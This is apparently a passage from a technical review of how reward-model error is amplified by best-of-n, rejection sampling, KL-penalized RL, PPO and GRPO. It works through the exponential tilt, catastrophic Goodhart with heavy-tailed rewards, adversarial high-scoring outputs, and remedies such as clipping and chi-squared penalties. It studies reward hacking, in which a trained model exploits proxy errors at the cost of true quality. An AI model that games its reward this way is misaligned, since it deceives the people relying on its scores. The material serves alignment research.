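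The chi-squared divergence between the new and old choices also equals Var(Q)/S². Russo calls this quantity action-influence and proves that success conditioning maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement among all updates whose chi-squared divergence from the old choices is no larger than this. Methods that limit an update in this way are called trust-region methods. Here the data, not the developer, determine the limit.

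Suppose a model chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After success conditioning, it chooses them with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, and its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%, so the update achieves only 1% of the possible gain. If the actions instead succeed 10% and 90% of the time, the success rate rises from 50% to 82%.

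A chi-squared limit differs most from a KL limit for rare actions. If an action has a base probability of one in a million, a KL limit of 1 nat allows its probability to rise to about 9.5%, while a chi-squared limit of 1 allows only about 0.1%.

Exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of meeting the criterion used for filtering, but it can lower true quality if that criterion is flawed. Russo's results describe the ideal update and mostly leave out the effects of limited data and imperfect training. They also connect the update to reinforcement learning, because taking a single gradient step before collecting new attempts gives REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

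### Selecting for luck

In a random environment, an attempt may succeed through good luck despite a poor choice, and training on that attempt can copy the choice but not the luck. Suppose an agent takes a sure payoff of 60 half the time and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays 30 on average, so the agent averages 45.

| Filter | Average payoff in the accepted attempts | How often the trained agent takes the sure payoff | Trained agent's average payoff |
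|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 50% | 45 |
| Accept with probability payoff/100 | 73 | 67% | 50 |
| Accept payoffs above 50 | 69 | 77% | 53 |
| Accept payoffs above 80 | 100 | 0% | 30 |

The strictest filter accepts outputs that return more than 80, and only winning gambles do. The agent trained on them therefore learns to gamble every time and performs worst, even though its training data looks best.

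A payoff of 100 is worth 100 to someone who only wants to keep the best past result. But when choosing what to do next, the luck is evaluation noise, because the gamble's true quality is 30 and it happened to score 100. In the calibration curve for actions, attempts that scored 60 have an average quality of 60, while attempts that scored 100 have an average quality of 30, so conditioning correctly predicts the failure.

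Accepting attempts with a probability proportional to their payoff is safe, because an action's chance of acceptance is then proportional to its average payoff. Accepting only attempts whose payoff clears a threshold can do better or worse, and Russo shows that the result depends on how much the pass rate varies between actions and how well it correlates with their true value. In a simulation with 100 actions, moderately high thresholds favoured the one action that was reliably good and did much better than proportional acceptance. Very high thresholds favoured volatile actions with mediocre averages, and performance fell below the starting point.

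Repeating each action and averaging its payoffs reduces the effect of luck, but it helps only if the threshold is sensible. With ten plays per action and a threshold of 50, the agent's average payoff rises from 53 to almost 59. With a threshold of 80, the sure payoff never passes, so the agent still learns to gamble.

An agent that uses websites or other software can benefit from lucky events. Text generation alone has no random environment, because the same words always produce the same text, but a model can still guess correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It answers 40% correctly, so half of the explanations that pass a check of the final answer were written to support a guess.

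## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty: the distribution it aims at

Best-of-n and rejection sampling choose among a fixed model's outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so the resulting distribution is less obvious. With a KL penalty, the ideal distribution has an exact formula, which reweights the original model's outputs by score alone. A perfectly trained model would therefore satisfy the conditioning claim, as best-of-n does. But its weights grow exponentially with the score, so extreme errors have far more influence than they do under best-of-n.

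### The exponential tilt

The training objective adds up the model's average score and subtracts β points for every nat of KL divergence from the base distribution p. Training looks for the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[U] − β·KL(q‖p).

To find the best q, start from the exponential tilt,

q*(y) = p(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(U/β) over base outputs. Taking the logarithm of this formula, averaging over q and rearranging gives

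E_q[U] − β·KL(q‖p) = β ln Z − β·KL(q‖q*).

The term β ln Z is the same for every q. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilt is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result this way and notes that researchers in several fields, including statistical physics and control theory, found the same formula independently. Capping the KL divergence instead of penalizing it also gives a tilt, with β set by the cap.

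In the earlier example, half of base outputs score 1, 30% score 2 and 20% score 3. With β = 1, the unchanged model has an average score of 1.7 and no penalty, so its net value is 1.7. Producing only outputs that score 3 incurs a penalty of 1.61 nats, which leaves a net value of 1.39, lower than the unchanged model's. The tilt produces scores of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%. Its average score is 2.35 and its penalty is 0.32, for a net value of 2.03.

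If one output scores β points more than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the distribution, because Z grows by the same factor as the weights. The tilt therefore compares only outputs for the same prompt, as best-of-n does. Unlike best-of-n, it depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so the same β selects harder on prompts where the scores are more spread out.

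### The score as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base distribution is the prior, exp(U/β) is the evidence in favour of each output, and the tilt is the posterior. Maximizing the penalized objective then means bringing the model as close as possible to that posterior, a procedure called variational inference.

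The evidence here is soft, in that an output's odds change gradually with its score. A threshold of 90 rules out an output that scores 89 and treats 91 and 99 alike. Relative to an output scoring 91, a tilt with β = 5 lowers the odds of one scoring 89 by only a third and multiplies the odds of one scoring 99 by five. If scores have a maximum, the tilt is still literally conditioning, because the exact rejection sampler described earlier produces it by accepting or rejecting base outputs.

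On this reading, the penalty keeps the best distribution from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring output, which it would otherwise do even if the score measured quality perfectly. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They list translation, summarization and dialogue among the tasks where researchers have seen models lose fluency or variety in this way. Their reading also separates two possible failures: the target distribution may not express what people want, or training may not reach the target.

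The factor exp(U/β) gives a point of error exactly as much weight as a point of quality, so calling the score "evidence" does not make it reliable.

### How the tilt divides the gain

When quality and error are independent, the tilt divides its pressure in an unusually simple way. Since U = V + X, the weight splits into two factors:

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

The tilt therefore acts on quality and error separately, and they stay independent afterwards. Average quality is the same as it would be at the same β if the score contained no error. The error does increase the KL divergence, because part of the movement away from the base model goes into raising the error X.

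Suppose again that quality and error are both normal with variance 1. The tilt raises the average of each by 1/β and doesn't change their variances. At β = 0.53, average quality and average error each rise by 1.90. The total KL divergence is 3.6 nats, the same as for best-of-100, and each shift accounts for half of it. With a perfect proxy, the same gain in quality would take 1.8 nats.

| Weight | Setting at 3.6 nats | Average proxy score | Average quality |
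|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | β = 0.53 | 3.80 | 1.90 |
| Best-of-n | n = 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Threshold | top 2.7% | 3.27 | 1.63 |

Half of each method's gain in score is error, because all three methods use the same calibration curve, which here is a straight line with a slope of one half. The methods differ only in how much they raise the average score at a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. The tilt raises it the most, since by construction no distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher average score. It does this by making very high scores much more likely. An output with a score of 6 becomes about 2,400 times as likely under the tilt, but only 37 times as likely under the threshold and at most 100 times as likely under best-of-100. But about 22% of the tilt's outputs score too low to pass the threshold.

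*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that no algorithm can exceed the tilt's gain here. If base scores have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ², the average score can rise by at most √(2σ²·KL). Korbak and colleagues admitted that their account did not explain why the average reward in some RLHF experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh's result helps explain the pattern, because the tilt follows that curve exactly when scores are Gaussian.

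These results depend heavily on the error being independent of quality. In the earlier example, half of the outputs are good and half bad, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones. As β falls, the share of good outputs under the tilt rises from 50% to a peak of 54% at β = 3, returns to 50% at β = 1.5, and drops to 38% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 0.5. These figures are for the exact optima, so the decline is not due to imperfect training, and the target distribution under a KL penalty can itself be overoptimized.

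The general reason is that the KL penalty depends only on the trained model and the reference model, so its value is the same whichever answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives this reason in its analysis of RL that uses automatic checkers as the reward.

### When best-of-n and the tilt coincide

The best-of-n weight derived earlier, n·F(u)^(n−1), is an exponential function of the score u only if ln F(u) is linear in u. This requires the scores to have a maximum and the distance below it to follow an exponential distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-n and KL-penalized reinforcement learning then match exactly and that, if no two outputs share a score, this is the only case in which they match. If the distance below the maximum averages one point, best-of-11 is identical to a tilt with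 β = 0.1.

They also prove that the KL divergence per token between the two methods' output distributions goes to zero as texts get longer, in a simplified language model where each token depends on a limited context and the total score is a sum of local scores. The total divergence can still grow, but more slowly than the length of the text. The result requires the number of draws to grow exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 22,000 draws.

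Mroueh bounds the gap for scores with a fixed range, but the bound is too loose to show that the methods are close. At 3.6 nats, it is at least 26 nats for any distribution of scores, while the actual gap in the Gaussian example is about half a nat. The two methods have similar average scores in that example, but the tilt's scores are more than twice as spread out.

### One adversarial sentence

Chan's example shows how much the methods can differ. It has a million ordinary sentences, scored from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence scored 100,000. Suppose all the sentences are equally likely under the base model.

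| Method | KL (nats) | Average score of ordinary sentences | Chance of the adversarial sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, β = 10,000 | 0.19 | 50.1 | 2% |
| Tilt, β = 5,000 | 13.8 | 50.2 | 99.8% |
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 67 | 2 in a million |
| Threshold of 99 | 4.6 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 |

No setting of the KL penalty both selects good ordinary sentences and avoids the adversarial one. β has to fall to about 10 before the tilt chooses effectively among ordinary sentences. At β = 10,000, the adversarial sentence already has a 2% probability, while the average ordinary score has risen by less than 0.1. At β = 5,000, the adversarial sentence has nearly all the probability.

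Best-of-2 has the same KL divergence as the weaker tilt, 0.19 nats, and does what its designer wanted. But the tilt does far better on the objective, with an average score of about 2,200 compared with 67. The higher score outweighs the KL penalty for a 2% chance of an absurd output, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the probability increases. Here that factor is more than 20,000, but its logarithm is only 10.

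### Heavy tails and the penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a set of theorems about this weakness. In Theorem 1, they show that if scores have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, there is another distribution whose average is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the original is as close to zero as you like.

The construction uses a high threshold t and raises the total probability of scores above it to about c/t, leaving relative odds unchanged on each side of t. Outputs above the threshold score at least t, so they add at least c to the average. The KL divergence in nats is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks as the threshold rises.

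| Chance of a score above x | Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | Gain in average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/x³ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| exp(−x) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| exp(−x) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10 |

Theorem 2 shows that when a quantity is light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits its average, which returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. If true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a change of 0.0003 nats can move its average by at most 0.024. Under Theorem 1, the proxy score can still rise by 15 points, or by 15,000 with a higher threshold, while quality hardly moves. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

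Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which choose one token at a time. The prompt and tokens determine the text, and the score depends only on the finished text. A model can reproduce any distribution over texts by giving each token its conditional probability under that distribution. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore reproduce the harmful distribution of Theorem 1. That distribution is also a score-only reweighting, so the calibration curve correctly predicts its poor quality, and a method that behaves like conditioning can still do badly if it conditions on the wrong scores.

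Such a model would be hard to recognize from its ordinary behaviour. In the second row of the table, someone who read a thousand outputs would have a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one. An extreme output would be easier to spot by its score, because the training log would contain a value above a million among values that average 1.5, but only if training had sampled such an output.

In Theorem 4, quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Average quality under the tilt then grows without limit as β goes to zero. The exponential weight splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error, so the tilt acts on quality as if there were no error, and lowering β keeps raising its average. The tails must be light enough for Z to be finite at every β, as they are for Gaussian error. With Laplace error of scale b, the optimum exists only while β is larger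 than b, and average quality rises only to the plateau it reaches under a threshold.

Theorem 1 shows that bad policies can score well, but it does not show that training will find them. With heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite and the penalized objective has no maximum, so there is no single target distribution to analyse. Kwa and colleagues stress that the harmful policies are just one of many families that do well on the objective, and that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case quality could also grow.

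They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence near a fixed value, as some RLHF systems do by adjusting β during training. In such a setup, a model might be able to change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. Finding larger errors to exploit adds very little divergence. Once the errors are large, exploiting them slightly more often raises the score more than improving the answers does, so the model gets the highest score at a fixed divergence by giving up quality.

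Best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure, in which the score rises without limit at almost no divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* for sub-Weibull scores, whose chance of exceeding x falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ, up to a constant factor. The average score under best-of-n then grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). Tails are heavy when θ is below 1. At θ = 0.5, for example, going from 100 draws to 10,000 multiplies the bound by roughly four.

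This result doesn't cover power-law tails such as 1/x³, but a cruder argument does. Best-of-n never makes an output more than n times as likely, so it can't raise the average of a non-negative score by more than a factor of n. Both arguments limit the proxy score but don't guarantee that quality improves. With independent heavy-tailed error, best-of-n still loses its gains in quality as n grows.

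### The tails of real reward models

Whether this matters for current systems depends on how reward models behave at the extremes. Kwa and colleagues examined a reward model built on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and the scores for Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a much less realistic base distribution than a chat model's texts.

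Sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and raise average reward by less than 0.03. Keeping only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of the base model's outputs would give the same divergence and raise average reward far more.

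This is decent evidence that the catastrophe in Theorem 1 was not a risk for these two models, but it can't establish that their tails are light everywhere, because the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences. A language model with a maximum length has finitely many outputs, so its scores can't technically be heavy-tailed. But this offers little protection, since one extreme score among a million was enough to cause the problem in Chan's example.

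### Clipping and bounded rewards

The simplest remedy is to cap the score. If rewards lie between 0 and B, Z is finite at every β, and the tilt can raise the probability of one output relative to another by a factor of at most exp(B/β). In Chan's example, clipping scores at 100 gives the adversarial sentence the same score as the best ordinary ones. A tilt with β = 10 then raises the average score of ordinary sentences to 90, and the adversarial sentence appears about once in 100,000 outputs.

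Clipping removes the influence of a few enormous errors, but it can't help when a large share of the outputs at the ceiling are bad. It can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that gets much of its true reward from rare, very large gains and losses. Clipping would remove the agent's reason to take account of them. In Atari games, however, researchers have long clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1 without much harm.

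If graded outputs are available, a developer can do better than a flat ceiling by replacing each score with its value on the calibration curve and tilting by that value. Among score-only methods, this gives the highest average quality for a given KL divergence. With equal-variance Gaussian error, it halves every score, which has the same effect as doubling β. With Student-t error, it lowers the most extreme scores, because the curve returns to the base average there. As with every use of the curve, the difficulty is that very few graded outputs have extreme scores.

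### A chi-squared penalty

Another remedy is to penalize chi-squared divergence, which increases much more than KL divergence when probabilities rise by a large factor. In Chan's example, giving the adversarial sentence a 2% chance adds about 0.2 to the KL divergence but about 460 to the chi-squared divergence.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive this penalty from Laidlaw's guarantee, mentioned earlier. With r as the correlation between score and quality under the base distribution, and σ_U and σ_V as their standard deviations there, the guarantee is

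gain in quality / σ_V ≥ (1/r) · (gain in score / σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

Maximizing the right-hand side means maximizing the average score minus σ_U·√(1 − r²) times the square root of the divergence. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty. In the equal-variance Gaussian example, r is 0.71. For best-of-2, the formula guarantees a gain in quality of at least 0.22, and the true gain is 0.40. For a filter that keeps the top tenth, the guaranteed gain is negative, although the true gain is 1.24. A positive guarantee therefore rules out a result worse than the base model, but quality can still rise when the guarantee is negative.

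Zhang and colleagues show that the best distribution under a chi-squared limit uses the linear weight of pessimistic best-of-n, with some cut-off t. With t = 0, ordinary sentences in Chan's example average 67 and the adversarial one appears once in 500 outputs, which is much better than any exponential tilt can do. Raising t to 90 brings the ordinary average to 97 but gives the adversarial sentence a 17% chance of appearing, whereas a simple threshold of 90 would produce it once in 100,000 outputs. The linear weight is still sensitive to extreme scores, though less so than the exponential one.

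Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in RLHF, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the measure of true quality. The base model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best setting for each, the KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94. This difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent. The experiment is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing one of the two over the other.

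In tasks with many steps, it matters more where the penalty applies. In one of their simulations, an agent gave insulin to patients with diabetes, using a proxy that put too much weight on saving money. A small change in each dose can lead to very different blood sugar levels over time. With either kind of divergence, penalizing changes in the choice of dose failed to improve on the base policy, but penalizing changes in the combinations of patient state and dose that occurred removed most of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

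*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that KL is not special in learning speed either. For a general class of divergences, it gives algorithms that collect new feedback during training and whose shortfall from the best penalized policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. Direct preference optimization also has a chi-squared version.

### When the formula no longer settles the outcome

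No penalty changes the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge for this reason and argues for improving the reward itself. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Two training procedures can also have the same ideal optimum but give different results. Some developers periodically reset the reference model to the latest trained model. Each round ideally multiplies the distribution by exp(U/β) again, so k rounds have the same optimum as a single run with β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirms that resets and a smaller β reach equivalent proxy rewards in experiments, but true reward was significantly higher with resets. The formula for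 the optimum can't explain this difference.

Many recent large-scale training runs drop the penalty, especially when an automatic check supplies the reward. With a pass-or-fail score and a very small β, the optimum is the base distribution conditioned on passing. If β is zero, however, every distribution over passing outputs is optimal, including one that repeats a single answer, so the result depends on the path that training takes.

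## Policy-gradient training: how the route changes the result

When the objective doesn't determine where training ends, the result depends on how each update moves probability between outputs. This is also true with a penalty, because developers usually stop training well before the optimum. Best-of-n and rejection sampling never change the relative probability of two outputs with the same score, but policy-gradient updates usually do.

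### Three update rules

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. The model produces an output y, the proxy scores it, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline b, usually the average score. It then changes the model's weights by

η · (U(y) − b) · ∇ ln π(y),

where π(y) is the current model's probability of y, ∇ ln π(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability fastest, and η is the step size. Outputs that beat the baseline become more likely and the others less likely. Averaged over many samples, the update follows the steepest increase in the average score. The baseline doesn't change this average direction, but it makes single updates less erratic.

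PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates the baseline with a second network and uses each batch of outputs for several updates. After the first update, the model differs from the one that produced the batch, so PPO multiplies each output's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also clips this ratio. With the common limit of 0.2, an above-average output stops contributing once it is 20% more likely than it was originally, and a below-average output stops once it is 20% less likely.

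GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, does without the second network. It draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and gives each one an advantage,

A = (U(y) − group average) / group standard deviation.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If two of eight answers pass a test, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

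### Equal scores, unequal gains

The effect of these updates is easiest to see in a model that has one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Raising the logit of y therefore raises π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers the probability of any other output y′ at the rate π(y)π(y′). Multiplying these rates by the scores and adding them up gives the slope of the average score Ū:

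slope for the logit of y = π(y) · (U(y) − Ū).

An ordinary gradient step changes each logit in proportion to this slope. The factor π(y) appears because the model learns about an output only when it samples that output. If two outputs have the same above-average score, the logit of the more likely one increases more.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. A and B both score 1 and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while C scores 0 and has a probability of 0.6. The average score is 0.4, so the slopes are 0.18 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.24 for C. Conditioning on a score of 1 would remove C and keep the ratio of A to B at 3 to 1. A gradient step with η = 1 raises that ratio to 3.4 to 1, and further steps keep raising it.

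| Share of outputs scoring 1 | A to B under conditioning | A to B under ordinary gradient | B's probability under ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 3 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 3 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 3 to 1 | 74 to 1 | 1.3% |

These figures are for very small steps with exact gradients, so sampling error doesn't explain them. The ratio has no upper limit.

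If A is a false pass and B is truly correct, the calibration curve predicts that 25% of passing outputs will be correct, but after training to a 99% pass rate, only 4% are. If A is the correct one, the curve predicts 75%, and the share after training is 96%. The ordinary gradient favors whichever way of scoring well was already more common, so it can produce a higher or lower share of correct outputs than conditioning does.

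Natural policy gradient removes this distortion. It measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, rather than by how much the logits change. The conversion uses a matrix, the Fisher information, with π(y) − π(y)² on the diagonal and −π(y)π(y′) everywhere else. Multiplying this matrix by the list of scores gives π(y)(U(y) − Ū), which is exactly the ordinary gradient. Natural policy gradient reverses the multiplication and recovers the scores themselves, so each step raises the logit of y by ηU(y), apart from a constant that cancels in the softmax. After k steps,

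π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(kη · U(y)).

This is the exponential tilt with β = 1/(kη). The route passes through tilts of increasing strength, and the ratio of A to B stays at 3 to 1 throughout. Stopping early has the same effect as choosing a larger β.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the model. For a model with 8 billion weights, the matrix has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. PPO's clipping is a substitute that needs much less computation. In the table of outputs, it brings the gains of A and B closer together if each batch supplies enough updates for both to reach the 20% limit. With fewer updates, A still gains more than B.

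A KL penalty also helps eventually. The penalized gradient has the same form, with U(y) − β ln(π(y)/p(y)) in place of U(y), and it is zero only at the tilt among distributions that give every output some probability. The penalty therefore pulls the ratio of A to B back towards 3 to 1, but a run that stops early keeps some of the distortion.

### Does RL find the nearest successful model?

However, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that with pass-or-fail rewards and no penalty, policy gradient converges to the always-successful model with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model. In the three-output example, that model would produce A and B in a 3 to 1 ratio, the same as conditioning.

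The proof treats training as repeated rounds of filtering the current model's outputs and fitting the model to those that pass. A REINFORCE update with scores of 1 and 0 is a gradient step towards that fit. The theorem assumes that the available models form an exponential family, in which log probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to a constant. It also assumes that some available model always succeeds, and that any fitting errors add up to a finite total over the whole run.

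The last assumption fails in the example. A complete fit would reach 3 to 1 in a single round, but an ordinary update takes one small step and then draws new outputs. Each update leaves an error roughly equal to the remaining failure rate, which shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so the sum of these errors grows without limit. Even a finite sum does not guarantee the theorem's conclusion. If the first round is a single ordinary step, which moves the ratio of A to B to 3.4 to 1, and every later fit is perfect, the ratio stays at 3.4 to 1.

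The experiments in *RL's Razor* support a weaker claim. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either with GRPO and no KL penalty or by supervised training on fixed example answers. Other language models wrote the example answers for the first two tasks. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the RL model kept more of its old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared four training objectives on the science questions. The methods that learned from the model's own outputs changed the model less, as measured by KL divergence, whether or not they also learned from failures.

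RL stays closer to the starting model than training on someone else's answers does, but it may not stay as close as possible. In a small test with handwritten digits, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the successful distribution nearest to the starting model and trained a network on labels drawn from it. That network forgot even less than the RL one, which suggests that RL had not quite reached the nearest solution.

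*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses how training with a very small KL penalty can go wrong. Such training aims at the filtered distribution, meaning the base distribution conditioned on passing, and it works if the trained model can represent that distribution. If it can't, the objective ranks the available models by their pass rate minus β times their KL divergence from the base. With β = 0.01, one extra percentage point of passing offsets a whole nat of divergence, and the models that pass most often may be those that repeat a few safe outputs.

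Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that pass if the first token equals the last. The base model passes 35% of the time. The trained model's choice of third token can depend only on the second, so it can't copy the first directly. It puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. In the filtered distribution, the six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 have about half of the probability.

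Fitting the same restricted model to the filtered distribution by maximum likelihood instead, as in training on accepted outputs, preserves the variety, but the resulting model passes only 39% of the time. No model of this kind can both pass reliably and keep the filtered distribution's variety.

The collapse can happen even when the model can represent the filtered distribution exactly. Dymetman repeated the experiment with such a model, and with small values of β it still produced almost the same sequence every time. The early updates pushed so hard towards passing the filter that the model became almost deterministic before it got near its target. Starting from a solution obtained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the collapse was caused by the route training took to the target.

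Pass-or-fail training therefore behaves like filtering only when two conditions hold. The model must be able to represent the filtered distribution, and the optimizer must either complete each fit or correct for the factor π(y). The usual training of large language models guarantees neither condition. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family and may miss the nearest solution. Dymetman links the collapse to a pattern in reasoning models, which after RL often solve more problems than before with a single attempt but fewer with many attempts.

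### The target that GRPO sets

GRPO has a KL-like penalty, but its ideal endpoint is not the exponential tilt. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, leave clipping aside and find the distributions at which the algorithm stops moving. Every output that keeps some probability satisfies

π(y) = p(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the average advantage of y in groups drawn from the final model. For small A/β this is close to an exponential weight, but it shoots up as A/β approaches 1. An output with a high advantage therefore keeps gaining probability until it is common enough to raise the group average and bring its own advantage below β.

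Part of the difference comes from the KL penalty. GRPO estimates the divergence with a formula that gives the right value on average but has the gradient of KL(p‖π), in which the two distributions are swapped. The rest comes from dividing the rewards by their standard deviation σ, which changes the effective penalty coefficient from β to βσ.

Suppose 1% of base answers are correct, and answers score 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the ordinary tilt raises the share of correct answers to 7%, while GRPO with large groups raises it to 80%. At the start, correct answers are so rare that σ is only 0.1, which gives each of them an advantage of about 10.

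*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a true KL penalty, the best model in each round is the base distribution multiplied by exp(A/β), with the advantages A taken from the previous round's model. Vojnovic and Yun note that if the developer also stops dividing by σ, the ordinary tilt returns.

All these targets depend only on an output's score, so reaching any of them would still leave A and B at 3 to 1, and the calibration curve would still predict average quality. GRPO's target is dangerous because it can treat small differences in score like large ones. In a group of two, the higher scorer gets an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1, whether the scores are 9 and 2 or 7.01 and 7.00. When all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, the remaining differences in score are mostly proxy error, and GRPO optimizes for them as strongly as it does for real differences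 in quality on other prompts.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Without that division, training has the opposite problem, because the slope π(y)(U(y) − Ū) is close to zero for every output when all the likely outputs have nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that, as reward variance falls, the time policy gradient needs to raise average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the lower bound on this time ten times larger.

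Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the likely outputs almost the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that, for tabular policies, training with such a model can raise true quality arbitrarily slowly, while training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly if that model scores one truly good output much higher than the rest.

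They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model as the gold standard. They trained five weaker reward models and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Pairs of the model's own outputs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained proxies | 59–66% | 0.31–0.63 |
| Gold scores | 100% | 0.26 |
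| Squeezed gold scores | 100% | 0.11 |

Training on the squeezed scores raised gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised gold reward more than training on the gold scores did. This advantage was temporary because gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could then fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

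High reward variance does not help if it comes from error. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score for every starting model, but it was inaccurate, and gold reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also differed between language models, since outputs that are common for one may be rare for another.

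Best-of-n doesn't have this speed problem because it uses only the ranks of the scores, so compressing them without changing their order doesn't affect which response it picks. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. A reward model that is ideal for best-of-n can therefore be a poor choice for a short RL run. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, should remove much of the disadvantage, but it would also magnify error on prompts where quality barely varies.

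### What shared weights add

In a table, an update to the answers for one prompt leaves every other prompt alone. A neural network uses the same weights for all of them. After a small update on output y for prompt x, the log probability of output y′ for prompt x′ changes by approximately

η · A(y) · ⟨∇ ln π(y′|x′), ∇ ln π(y|x)⟩,

where the brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the same changes to the weights would make both outputs more likely. An output can therefore become more likely because it resembles high-scoring answers to other prompts, whatever its own score.

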